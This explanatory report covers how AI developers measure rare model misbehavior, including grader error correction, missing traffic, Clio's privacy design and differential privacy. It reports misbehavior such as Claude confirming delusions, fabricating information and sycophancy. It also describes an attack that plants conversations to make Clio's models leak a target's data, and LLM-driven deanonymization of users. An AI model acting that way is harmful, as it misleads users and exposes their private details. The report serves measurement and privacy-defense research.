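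To estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples, the team draws replies from a deliberately less safe version of the model. It then multiplies each result by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and altered models, respectively, would write reply x. This method, called importance sampling, matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It needs no additional user conversations, but it gives a probability for only one prompt, so the developer still needs real traffic to learn how often people send similar prompts.

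### Grader error

Even with a perfect sample, a grader's mistakes can make a rare rate look many times higher than it is. A grader's sensitivity, r, is the share of misbehaving replies that it flags. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of acceptable replies that it flags by mistake. Suppose r is 90%, f is 0.1%, and 10 of 100,000 replies misbehave. The grader flags 9 of those 10 and about 100 of the 99,990 acceptable replies. The measured rate is then about 109 per 100,000, almost eleven times the true rate, and only 8% of the flags are correct.

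As Dobi and colleagues point out, false positives matter far more than missed cases when a behavior is rare. Halving the sensitivity in this example would lower the number of flags from 109 to about 105, while halving the false-positive rate would lower it to 59.

OpenAI's graders must have lower false-positive rates than this in several categories. The self-harm grader flagged only 3.7 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.4, so its false-positive rate cannot have been above about 0.0037%. But any share of those 3.7 flags could be wrong. Williams and colleagues describe their graders as validated but possibly imperfect. The agreement between their forecasts and the observed rates does not show that the flags were correct, because the same graders produced both and would make many of the same mistakes in both.

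#### Correcting the rate

If a developer knows a grader's error rates, it can correct for them. The share of turns that the grader flags, p, consists of correct flags and false ones:

p = rθ + f(1 − θ).

Solving for the true rate gives

θ = (p − f) / (r − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI graders. In the example, it gives (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) ≈ 0.0001, the correct rate of 10 per 100,000.

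Suppose that the false-positive rate is really 0.11%. The same 109 flags then give an estimated rate of (0.00109 − 0.0011) / (0.9 − 0.0011) ≈ −0.00001, or about −1 per 100,000. This estimate, which is impossible as a true rate, is negative because the grader flagged slightly fewer replies than its false positives alone should produce. The data are therefore compatible with no misbehavior.

When the behavior is common, the correction is much less sensitive to classifier errors. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) uses an automatic classifier to estimate the share of add-on "skills" for AI agents that have security vulnerabilities. The classifier's false-positive rate was 5.8%, far higher than 0.1%, and it missed 17.5% of the vulnerable skills. Correcting for these errors only moved the estimate from 26.1% to 26.5%, because the false positives and the missed skills nearly canceled out. At a true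 rate of 10 per 100,000, the same classifier would flag about 5,800 of every 100,000 items.

Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the running example, the false-positive rate is over nine tenths of the measured rate.

#### How much people would have to read

To find a grader's error rates, people have to label some replies and compare their labels with the grader's. Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 380,000 human labels. The corrected misbehavior rate would still be uncertain by about 11 per 100,000 in either direction. If the developer instead estimated the rate from those labels alone, they would include about 38 cases of misbehavior, and the uncertainty would be only about 3 per 100,000.

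This follows from Lee and colleagues' formula for the uncertainty of the corrected rate. With m randomly chosen human labels and unlimited grading, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is roughly f / [m(r − f)²] when false positives are the main problem. The variance of a rate based on the human labels alone is about θ/m. The correction is therefore worth making only if the false-positive rate f is somewhat lower than the true misbehavior rate θ. Few graders for rare behaviors are likely to meet this condition, and the developer doesn't know the true rate in advance.

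A newer method, prediction-powered inference, takes the grader's average over all turns and subtracts the average difference between grader and human on the turns that people labeled. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimate has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. A tuned version gives the grader less weight when it is unreliable. But by their formula, even the tuned version would reduce the variance in the running example by only about 7% compared with using the human labels alone.

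Lee and colleagues still prefer the older correction because it remains valid when the share of misbehavior in the human-labeled set differs from that in real traffic. A developer can therefore include many known cases of misbehavior in the set to measure the grader's sensitivity. The correction requires the grader to have the same error rates on the labeled set as on real traffic, which may not hold if the known cases are unusually obvious.

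*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method whose guarantee depends only on people checking randomly selected items, not on the grader's accuracy. In experiments with roughly 500 to 1,500 human labels, the method stayed valid when all the graders failed together on about 8% of items. But if misbehavior occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a random sample of 1,500 replies has only about a one-in-seven chance of including at least one case.

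It is more practical for people to read only the flagged replies. In the example, they would read 109 replies per 100,000 turns and find 9 real cases. This removes the false positives and gives a trustworthy minimum for the rate, but it doesn't show how many cases the grader missed. Even if people also read 10,000 unflagged replies and find no cases, the grader could still be missing up to 30 per 100,000.

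Reading only the flagged conversations also concentrates the intrusion on sensitive ones. Reviewers would read about eleven wrongly flagged conversations for every real case. Dobi and colleagues find that false positives mostly lie close to the policy line, so a self-harm grader's would mostly be conversations about distress.

#### Comparing models

Grader errors may not cancel out when a developer compares two models. Suppose both models misbehave in 10 of every 100,000 replies, but the grader's false-positive rate is 0.10% on the first model's replies and 0.11% on the second's, perhaps because the second model writes in a different style. The grader flags 109 replies per 100,000 from the first model and 119 from the second. If the developer corrects both figures with the first model's error rates, the second model appears to misbehave 21 times per 100,000, about twice as often as the first.

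*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) demonstrates this problem with real models answering exam questions. In one subject, sharing the error rates between models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends checking r − f, the denominator of the correction, for each model separately. This is good advice for common outcomes, but it would give no warning here because r − f is about 0.9 for both models, which looks excellent, and differs between them by only 0.0001. De-identification software could cause such a difference, and OpenAI suspects it does for fabricated facts.

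#### Graders that miss whole kinds of misbehavior

If the grader flags nothing, there is nothing to correct. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. An automatic check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. This was mostly because of how the company had connected its software. The check responded only to crashes and violations of a few fixed rules, and did not use the AI grader's quality scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the grader noted suspected bugs in 125, but none of these notes made the check fail.

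The grader was also weak at catching problems that only show up across several turns, such as the chatbot losing track of what is in the customer's cart. This was one small system with scripted conversations, so the grader's miss rate is weak evidence about other graders. But it does show why a developer should investigate a reported rate of zero before trusting it.

#### What can replace reading users' chats

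Synthetic examples can replace some human reading of private conversations, mainly for measuring sensitivity. Developers can write or generate replies that clearly misbehave and count how many the grader flags. This may overestimate sensitivity, since invented cases tend to be clearer than real ones. Synthetic examples are less suitable for measuring false positives, because these come from the variety of ordinary use, such as a novelist's violent scene or a student's essay about propaganda.

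Conversations from people who agreed to share them are better for this purpose, because people can read them without intruding on anyone else. The public dataset WildChat contains anonymized conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish them. Williams and colleagues tested how well WildChat can stand in for current traffic by having newer models answer 100,000 of its conversations. The rates differed from production rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent traffic. A false-positive rate measured on WildChat could be off in a similar way, and the correction is unreliable unless that rate is almost exactly right.

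Human labels are not perfectly reliable either. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) concludes that expert ratings remain the standard for safety and mental health. But the clinicians OpenAI consulted often disagreed about replies in difficult mental health conversations. In borderline cases like these, a false-positive rate depends on which expert labels the replies.

### Missing traffic

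The remaining error comes from conversations that the developer cannot or will not examine, such as the opt-outs, temporary chats and business traffic missing from OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4. If a developer sees a share c of all turns, the true rate is

θ = c·θ_seen + (1 − c)·θ_unseen.

Suppose the developer sees 60% of traffic and publishes the rate it finds there, 10 cases per 100,000 turns. If the rate in the other 40% is 30 per 100,000, the true overall rate is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18 per 100,000, almost twice the published figure.

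A larger sample of the visible traffic does not correct the error. The 95% confidence interval is about 8 to 12 with 1 million turns and about 9.4 to 10.6 with 10 million. Both intervals exclude the true rate of 18, and the narrower one makes the wrong estimate look more certain. Reweighting by selection probability doesn't correct the error either, because the missing turns had no chance of selection.

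The missing conversations probably differ from the measured ones. Someone may open a temporary chat because the subject is embarrassing or illegal. Companies that build the model into their own software can replace the developer's standing instructions with their own, which may make the model behave better or worse. The direction of the bias probably varies by behavior. For example, an office account may produce less sexual content than a personal one, but more false claims of finished work.

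Without any information about the missing 40%, the true rate in the example could be anywhere from 6 to about 40,000 per 100,000. A developer needs some assumption to narrow this range. If the unseen rate is between one third and three times the seen rate, the true rate is between about 7 and 18 per 100,000. Developers could publish such a range next to the measured rate, along with the share of traffic they excluded.

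A change in what the developer can see may also look like a change in the model. If half of the missing traffic became visible, the measured rate would rise from 10 to 15 per 100,000, even though neither the model nor its users had changed. Williams and colleagues list privacy updates among the events that can make past traffic a poor guide to future traffic.

OpenAI left out conversations with attached files because of technical limits in its software, which engineers can presumably fix. The gaps left by opt-outs and business contracts are harder to close because they involve promises to users. A developer could ask some of these users for permission to grade a random sample of their turns. Even 100,000 turns would be enough to distinguish a rate of 30 from a rate of 10, although the people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

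## Do removing names and summarizing conversations protect users?

Removing names from a conversation protects its author from a casual reader, but often not from someone trying to identify them. Summarizing large groups of conversations together protects authors much better, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, relies on it for research. Neither method sets a mathematical limit on what can leak, and both leave the original conversations on the developer's servers.

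### What de-identification leaves behind

Email addresses, phone numbers and ZIP codes follow fixed patterns, so a simple search rule can find them and replace them with placeholders. Names and street addresses are less regular, so finding them usually takes a trained model. A developer can also ask a language model to rewrite the conversation without identifying details.

Descriptions are harder to remove than identifiers. As Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, points out, pattern matching would miss a reference to a developer in a certain city who announced a startup on a certain day. Suppose a chat with no names or places shows that its author is a veterinarian, has newborn twins and is being sued by a former employer. If these facts apply to one in 3,000, one in 2,000 and one in 1,000 of 260 million American adults, and are independent, the expected number of adults who match all three is

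260,000,000 / (3,000 × 2,000 × 1,000) ≈ 0.04.

The author is therefore almost certainly the only match.

Language models have made it much easier to follow such clues. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent internet access along with pseudonymous profiles and conversations. The agent identified, with high precision, users of the forum Hacker News and participants in Anthropic Interviewer, a project in which an AI interviews people. This would have taken a human investigator hours. The team also built a method for matching two large collections of text. A model extracts clues about each author, a search by meaning finds likely matches, and a model compares the best candidates and rejects false ones.

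This method needs other text by or about the author, so people who have left few traces online are harder to find. A single chat also usually contains fewer clues than years of forum posts. But a colleague or former spouse may recognize the veterinarian without searching.

Developers could also delete mentions of jobs, illnesses and family, but graders need some of this information, for example to tell whether a reply invented a detail or took it from the user.

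### How Clio works

Anthropic's tool Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, lets researchers study conversations without reading them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version. Suppose Maria tells Claude that she is a nurse at a named hospital in Dayton, has slept badly since her divorce, and wants advice.

Clio first extracts attributes of a conversation, called facets. Code computes some, such as the number of turns, and a small language model produces others, including a summary of the user's request in at most two sentences. The model is instructed to omit names, locations, contact details and all other proper nouns. Maria's request might become "advice on insomnia after a divorce".

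Next, Clio converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard algorithm called k-means then groups summaries with similar lists into clusters, and Maria's summary goes into a cluster with other requests about sleep.

Clio then drops every cluster that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Without the rule on accounts, one person with many conversations could fill a cluster alone. Tamkin and colleagues do not give the minimums. In *CLIOPATRA*, an outside team (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio and assumed a minimum of 50 conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (August 2026) announced plans to raise the minimums substantially but also gave no figures.

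For each remaining cluster, a larger model reads 50 summaries from inside it and 50 from just outside, then writes a title and a two-sentence description, again under instructions to omit private details. Clio also arranges the clusters into a hierarchy so that analysts can move from broad topics to narrow ones.

Finally, a model audits each cluster's title and description, scoring them from 1 to 5. A 1 means the text could identify an individual, a 3 means it might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, and a 5 means it contains no identifying details. Clio removes clusters that fail the audit. The scale measures how identifiable people are, not how sensitive the subject is, so a description of severe suicidal thoughts can score 5.

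Analysts see the surviving descriptions and the size of each cluster. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

### Accuracy and rare behaviors

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations in 15 languages. Clio chose the correct topic from 20 broad options for 94% of them, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set about harmful subjects, which had 18 topics. The researchers attribute part of this drop to overlapping topics and to Claude's evasiveness about harmful material. People also checked Clio's summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate.

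These figures concern what people talked about, but a misbehavior rate depends on how the model behaved. Anthropic warns against citing them to support clusters that judge Claude's behavior, because the 2024 tests did not cover such judgments. Clio's descriptions tend to exaggerate problems. Its instructions slightly favor clusters that clearly describe harm, and Claude may describe ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". If asked for a flaw in every conversation, Claude will find one. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends a classifier with fixed categories, and it uses clusters only to understand what each category contains.

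The privacy protections make such errors harder to find. In a 2026 pilot, three outside research groups each wrote questions for Clio to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. They could test the questions only on WildChat, the public dataset, where they could read the conversations. Anthropic reports that some questions worked well there but produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, and nobody could check the answers against the original text.

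Minimum cluster sizes also hide rare behaviors. If the minimum is 50 and a behavior occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, a study of 250,000 conversations will contain about 25 cases, and Clio will drop the category. The expected number of cases reaches 50 only with 500,000 conversations, or with 50 million if all the cases must be in a language that accounts for 1% of traffic. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviors, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

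Readers can sometimes work out a missing count anyway. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration, so the remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic does not consider this a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or group.

### How much private information gets through

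Tamkin and colleagues ran the automated auditor on 5,000 conversations at three stages. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations and 1.5% of the summaries. Nearly all the final cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

The result depends on the auditor, which is itself a Claude model. The auditor was 98% accurate on 1,237 test descriptions, but Tamkin and colleagues made the unsafe ones by adding fictional private details to safe ones. The result is therefore good evidence that Clio catches obvious identifiers, but weaker evidence that it catches unusual combinations of facts.

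Several layers of protection also help less if they tend to miss the same details. Suppose the model that summarizes conversations, the model that describes clusters and the auditor each miss 10% of private details. If their errors are independent, one detail in 1,000 gets past all three, but if they all miss the same details, one in ten does. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge the risk of correlated failures, which seems realistic because all three are Claude models.

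### Exceptions for safety enforcement

Clio's strongest protections apply to research. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, and authorized staff can trace results to individual accounts. They can also read conversations that Anthropic has flagged for breaking its rules. Enforcement runs include some traffic from customers who build Claude into their own software, although Anthropic excludes certain accounts, such as those of trusted organizations whose data it has agreed not to retain.

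Anthropic has a good reason for these exceptions, because it cannot ban an account it cannot identify. Tamkin and colleagues describe a network of accounts that used Claude to generate keywords for search engine spam. No single conversation broke the rules, and the pattern became visible only when Clio grouped the conversations. Anthropic says it does not act automatically on clusters alone.

Clio also helped the company find errors in its safety classifiers. The team had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, then looked for clusters where its ratings disagreed with the classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This is a cheap way to find kinds of conversation that a classifier handles badly, but it can't measure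 the classifier's true error rates because it uses Claude's ratings as the standard.

### A rate measured with Clio

In January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published *Who's in Charge?*, which used Clio's methods to measure how often Claude might undermine users' judgment. They analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025, looking for three kinds of what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has reality distortion potential if it could give the user false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms a delusion. It has value judgment distortion potential if the user hands moral judgments to Claude. It has action distortion potential if the user hands over personal decisions.

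A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. If the rating was moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude had written. Clustering came last and was used only to describe the patterns.

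| Kind of distortion | Severe potential per 100,000 conversations | Signs of actual distortion per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 76 | 48 |
| Value judgment | about 48 | none found |
| Action | about 17 | 18 |

Anthropic's summary of the study reports severe rates of 1 in 2,100 conversations for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. For action distortion, signs of actual harm slightly outnumber severe cases because they can also appear in moderate ones.

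Sampling error is small. A rate of 76 per 100,000 corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 72 to 80 per 100,000. Grader error could be much larger. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human rating, but this counts a moderate case labeled severe as agreement. If moderate cases were five times as common as severe ones, labeling a tenth of the moderate cases severe would inflate the severe count by half. The initial filter lowers the count, since it removed slightly more than 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

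These three rates only partly measure misbehavior by the model. The criteria for value judgments and actions mainly describe a user who keeps asking Claude to decide. The reality distortion rate is the closest to a misbehavior rate, because a conversation counts as severe only if Claude confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information.

The average also depends heavily on the mix of topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software development made up about 40% of the sample, so a change in who uses Claude could change the overall rate even if the model stayed the same.

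Privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to studying single conversations. They could not measure how many users were affected, or whether someone acted on Claude's advice and mentioned it in a later chat. They therefore treat their figures for actual distortion as likely lower bounds.

### Protection without a formal guarantee

The main criticism of Clio is that its protections work only if language models follow their instructions. Annamalai and colleagues tested this by running a local copy of Clio on 100 synthetic medical conversations. When the copy used the same small Claude model as the original, 53% of the summaries from the first step still included the user's gender, 49% included the disease and 22% included the age.

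These figures look much worse than the 1.5% that Tamkin and colleagues found, but the two tests differ. Every synthetic conversation contained medical and personal details. Clio's own audit would often allow an age or a disease if no name was attached. These details can still help someone who already knows a few facts about a person learn more about them.

The team then simulated an attacker who knows a person's age, gender and one symptom and wants to learn their disease. The attacker plants conversations designed to join the target's cluster and trick the models into revealing its contents. With Claude models and 1,000 other conversations, the attack produced an answer for 17% of targets, and every answer was correct. Guessing from the known facts alone would have been right for about 24% of those same people. With 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms, the attack still produced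 correct answers for 2% of targets. That was only two people, so the result shows that a leak is possible but gives little evidence of how often one would occur.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for the likely reward. It publishes the dates a study covers only afterwards, and planted conversations would have to get through random sampling, automated checks and human review. The target's conversation must also be in the sample, and the chance of that is 1 in 400 if a study draws 250,000 conversations from 100 million. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know a study's design in advance, and that automated accounts already send large numbers of conversations to Claude.

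The practical risk from this attack is probably small for most users, but the critics are right that nobody can calculate it. Differential privacy limits what a result can reveal about one person's data, no matter what an attacker already knows or adds to the data, while Clio's safety depends on which attacks people have thought of and how well its current models resist them.

An outside audit gives some reassurance. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the clusters in its 2026 pilot, and they could not identify any. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description contained distinctive wording from the tool. The audit tested descriptions that Anthropic's staff had already reviewed by hand, and under its rules, an attacker could see only published material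 and could not plant conversations.

#### Copied text

*CanaryBench* shows that cluster summaries can leak private information if they copy text from conversations. Mehta generated 3,000 synthetic conversations and planted marked secrets, such as invented email addresses and phone numbers, with a probability of 60%. Mehta then clustered the conversations and published example text from each cluster. Of the 52 clusters that contained secrets, 50 (96.2%) leaked at least one. Only 2.8% of the planted secrets leaked, because each summary quoted only a few conversations.

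Mehta then dropped clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and removed text that matched known patterns. This reduced the leaks to zero and the published clusters from 54 to 32. The removal rules included patterns that matched the planted secrets, so the absence of leaks is weaker evidence of protection than it seems.

Like Clio, the setup uses k-means and a minimum cluster size, but it groups conversations by their words instead of their meaning and doesn't use a language model to write the summaries. The 96.2% is therefore not an estimate of Clio's leak rate. It does illustrate the risk of quoting users, which is somewhat relevant to the disempowerment study. One of that study's published summaries attributes the phrase "my brain cannot hold structure alone" to users. Sharma and colleagues say that their method produces illustrative quotes that are not verbatim, but readers can't check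 this, and someone who knows the author of a phrase could recognize a close version of it.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Tamkin and colleagues say that formal guarantees such as differential privacy and k-anonymity are difficult to apply to rich written descriptions. They chose instead to combine several imperfect protections and test the results regularly. They also argue that the public benefits from knowing how people use and misuse AI, and that having employees read conversations would be intrusive, slow and sometimes distressing for the employees. In 2026 Anthropic added that sharing no data would leave the world "navigating this technological change blind".

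This is a reasonable case for using Clio rather than having people read the conversations or reporting nothing. The technical argument is weaker than it was in 2024, because Liu and colleagues have since built Urania, which produces similar summaries with a formal privacy guarantee.

### Stored logs and the courts

Summaries protect users from the people who read the summaries, but the original conversations remain exposed for as long as the developer keeps them. In the clearest example, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations in the New York Times case.

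*OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the news organizations had first asked for 120 million conversations and that OpenAI negotiated the number down. This Ukrainian report dates the handover to December 2025, before Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026, and says OpenAI had redacted so much that the court called the sample unusable. A Russian report, *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (Darth Sahara, 2026), attributes the complaint to the plaintiffs instead. Either way, the complaint illustrates a problem for measurement, since redaction heavy enough to protect users can also remove what an analyst needs.

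Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the news organizations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing its ability to search them. They say OpenAI already had a database of about 78 million anonymized conversations, which it used internally to assess copyright infringement. OpenAI rejects the accusations and cites the protection of its users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026). On November 2, 2026, the copyright claims were still undecided and the parties were waiting for a ruling on summary judgment (a decision without a trial), according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

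If the account of the database is accurate, a collection that a company assembled to study its own model became a target in a lawsuit. The same could happen to a collection for measuring misbehavior. Clio would not prevent this, because the raw conversations stay on Anthropic's servers. Developers can reduce the exposure by deleting conversations soon after grading them, but then nobody can check the grades. A court can also forbid deletion. The news organizations accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of ChatGPT outputs in violation of such an order.

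## How much accuracy does differential privacy cost when a behavior is rare?

Differential privacy reduces accuracy very little when a developer publishes one misbehavior rate from a large sample. It can make a rate useless when each user can affect many counts, or when a year of weekly figures has to share one privacy budget. Accuracy suffers in these cases even in the central model, where the developer counts exactly and adds noise only to the totals.

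### The Laplace mechanism

Dwork and colleagues introduced the standard method, the Laplace mechanism, together with differential privacy itself. The developer first sets a contribution bound B, the most that one privacy unit can add to all the published counts together. It then adds a separate random number z to each count, drawn from a distribution with density

f(z) = (ε / 2B) · e^(−ε|z| / B).

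This curve has a sharp peak at zero and falls off equally on both sides. Removing Maria's data changes a true count by at most B. Shifting the curve by B changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as differential privacy requires. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 · B / ε.

Suppose a developer grades 1,000,000 turns, one per user, and the grader flags 100 of them for one behavior. Each user can change the count by at most 1, so at ε = 1 the noise added for privacy has a standard deviation of 1.4. The sampling error is about 10, and the two combine to √(10² + 1.4²) ≈ 10.1. Grader error matters much more here, because a false-positive rate that is off by 0.01 percentage points changes the count by 100.

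The noise depends only on B and ε, so it would be 1.4 for a thousand turns or a billion. It therefore has little effect on results from large samples but can noticeably distort small counts.

### Contribution bounds

Most users send more than one message, and developers track more than one behavior. Suppose the million turns come from 100,000 users with 10 turns each, and the developer publishes counts for 20 behaviors. In the worst case, the grader flags all of a user's turns for all 20 behaviors, so B is 200 and the noise on every count is 283, which is too large to reliably distinguish a count of 100 from zero. The noise has to cover this case because the guarantee must hold for every possible user, even though hardly any real user has such a history.

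Counting each user at most once per behavior lowers B to 20 and the noise to 28, but it measures affected users instead of flagged turns. If the 100 flags come from 100 different people, the count stays at 100. If they come from ten people who had every turn flagged, the count falls to 10, well below the noise. The developer could still measure a rate per turn by grading one random turn from each user, but the expected count would then be 10 in both cases.

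A cap between these extremes reduces noise but adds bias. Suppose, for a single behavior, that 60 users have one flagged turn each and one very active user has 40. At ε = 1, a cap of 40 counts all 100 flags but adds noise of 57, while a cap of 1 adds noise of only 1.4 but counts just 61 flags. The best cap, about 13, still leaves a typical error of 33. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) points out that such long tails are normal in real data and that the tail may be the most interesting part. The developer probably needs to know about a user whom the model misleads 40 times.

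The developer also has to choose the cap without leaking anything. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (Liu, Suresh and Zhu, 2022) presents a method whose error is at most roughly twice that of the best cap. Google's analytics system, described in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), sets aside a random part of the data to estimate the 83rd percentile of people's contributions. The estimate has to be differentially private. Otherwise, an attacker could mix Alice's record with 99 invented ones, arranged so that the percentile equals her value.

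A percentile of flags per user is hard to use when misbehavior is rare. If 99.9% of users have no flags, the 83rd percentile is zero. The developer would have to take the percentile among affected users only, and there may be too few of them for a reliable private estimate.

Wikipedia's traffic statistics show how much a tighter bound on each reader's contribution helps in practice. *Publishing Wikipedia usage data with strong privacy guarantees* (Adeleye, Berghel and colleagues, 2023) describes daily counts of views of each page from each country. The Wikimedia Foundation does not track readers, so for older data it could not tell which views came from the same person and instead protected a fixed number of views per day. Since February 2023, each reader's device has marked the first 10 different pages it visits in a day, and the server counts only marked views.

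| Period | Daily contribution protected | Standard deviation of noise | Smallest count published |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 to February 2017 | 300 views | 424 | 3,500 |
| February 2017 to February 2023 | 30 views | 42 | 450 |
| Since February 2023 | 10 different pages | 18 | 90 |

Part of the last improvement comes from a change in the type of noise. More than 95% of the counts in the newest data are within 50% of the true value. This accuracy is good enough to rank popular pages, but a developer could not use it to tell whether a misbehavior rate had risen by a third.

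### Repeated releases

Accuracy also falls as a developer publishes more counts about the same people, because the epsilons of the releases add up. Suppose the same million users each send one turn a week, and the developer publishes a weekly count for a year with a total ε of 1. Each release gets ε = 1/52, which raises the noise from 1.4 to about 74. The difference between two weekly counts then has noise of about 104, so the developer could easily miss a doubling from 100 flags to 200. If it published counts for 20 behaviors every week under the same total ε, counting each user at most once per behavior, the noise in each count would be 1,471.

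A single analysis can also draw on the privacy budget several times. In Urania, Liu and colleagues' conversation-summary tool, the total ε is the sum of the values for grouping the conversations, estimating the size of each group and choosing the keywords that describe it.

Many organizations avoid the growth by protecting one day or week of a person's data instead of the whole history. Adeleye and colleagues protect each reader's activity each day, so their stated guarantee does not weaken as days pass. They acknowledge that someone who regularly visits the same page over a long period could still become visible in the data.

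An ε means little to a user unless the developer also states the period it covers. Damien Desfontaines, a privacy researcher, has collected the settings of real systems in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*. Google's reports on people's movements during the COVID-19 pandemic used ε = 0.44 for each measure and up to six measures per person, for a total of up to 2.64 a day. If the daily totals are simply added, a person who appeared in all six measures every day would reach about 964 in a year. LinkedIn's tool for marketers uses 0.15 per query but allows each analyst a total of up to 34.9 a month.

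### When noise exceeds sampling error

If the expected count is m and the flags are independent, the variance from sampling is about m. The variance of the Laplace noise is 2B²/ε². Privacy noise is therefore larger than sampling error when

m < 2B² / ε².

With a bound of 1, the crossover is at 2 events for ε = 1 and at 200 events for ε = 0.1. It is at about 5,400 events for the weekly releases above and at 80,000 events for the developer who allows 200 flags per user.

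| Expected count (B = 1) | Error from sampling alone | With noise at ε = 1 | With noise at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 173% | 1,418% |
| 10 | 32% | 35% | 145% |
| 100 | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.5% |

The rule overstates how much privacy noise matters when a few users account for most of the flags, because sampling error is then larger. If every affected user has 10 flagged turns, the sampling variance of a count of m flagged turns is about 10m. With a bound of 10 flagged turns per user and ε = 1, sampling error then matches privacy noise at 20 flagged turns instead of 200.

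Suppose the developer wants the rate for a language that makes up 0.1% of the million turns. If each user writes in only one language, a breakdown by language uses no more of the budget than a single count. But the language has only 1,000 turns, so at the overall rate of 10 per 100,000 the expected number of flags is 0.1. The developer has about a 90% chance of finding none. If it finds one, the estimated rate is 100 per 100,000, which is ten times too high. The noise of 1.4 makes the estimate worse, but it would be unusable even without the noise. To expect even 10 flags in the language, the developer would need 100 million turns in total, and at that size noise of 1.4 would hardly matter.

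Privacy noise does matter if the model behaves much worse in that language than elsewhere. If it misbehaves in 3% of replies there, the developer should find about 30 cases. The problem is still obvious with noise of 1.4, but the weekly noise of 74 hides it. The same noise would barely affect the count for a language with thousands of cases. Near and Darais warn that differential privacy can create or amplify systemic bias in this way.

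### Comparing small counts

A developer often wants to know how much more common a behavior is in one model than in another, which means dividing one noisy count by another. Shoham and Ligett (2026), in *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio*, work out the uncertainty of such ratios. If two equally large groups of users produce X and Y rare events, and each user can affect only one count by 1, the variance of the logarithm of X/Y is approximately

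1/X + 1/Y + (2/ε²)(1/X² + 1/Y²).

The first two terms come from sampling and the last from privacy. The privacy term shrinks faster as the counts grow because it depends on their squares.

If the grader flags 100 turns from one model and 200 from its successor, the 95% confidence interval for the increase is 1.6-fold to 2.5-fold, and adding noise at ε = 1 doesn't visibly change it. At ε = 0.1 the interval is 1.4 to 3.0, which is still clear evidence of an increase. At ε = 1/52 it is roughly 0.4 to 10, so the developer could not tell whether the new model was better or worse.

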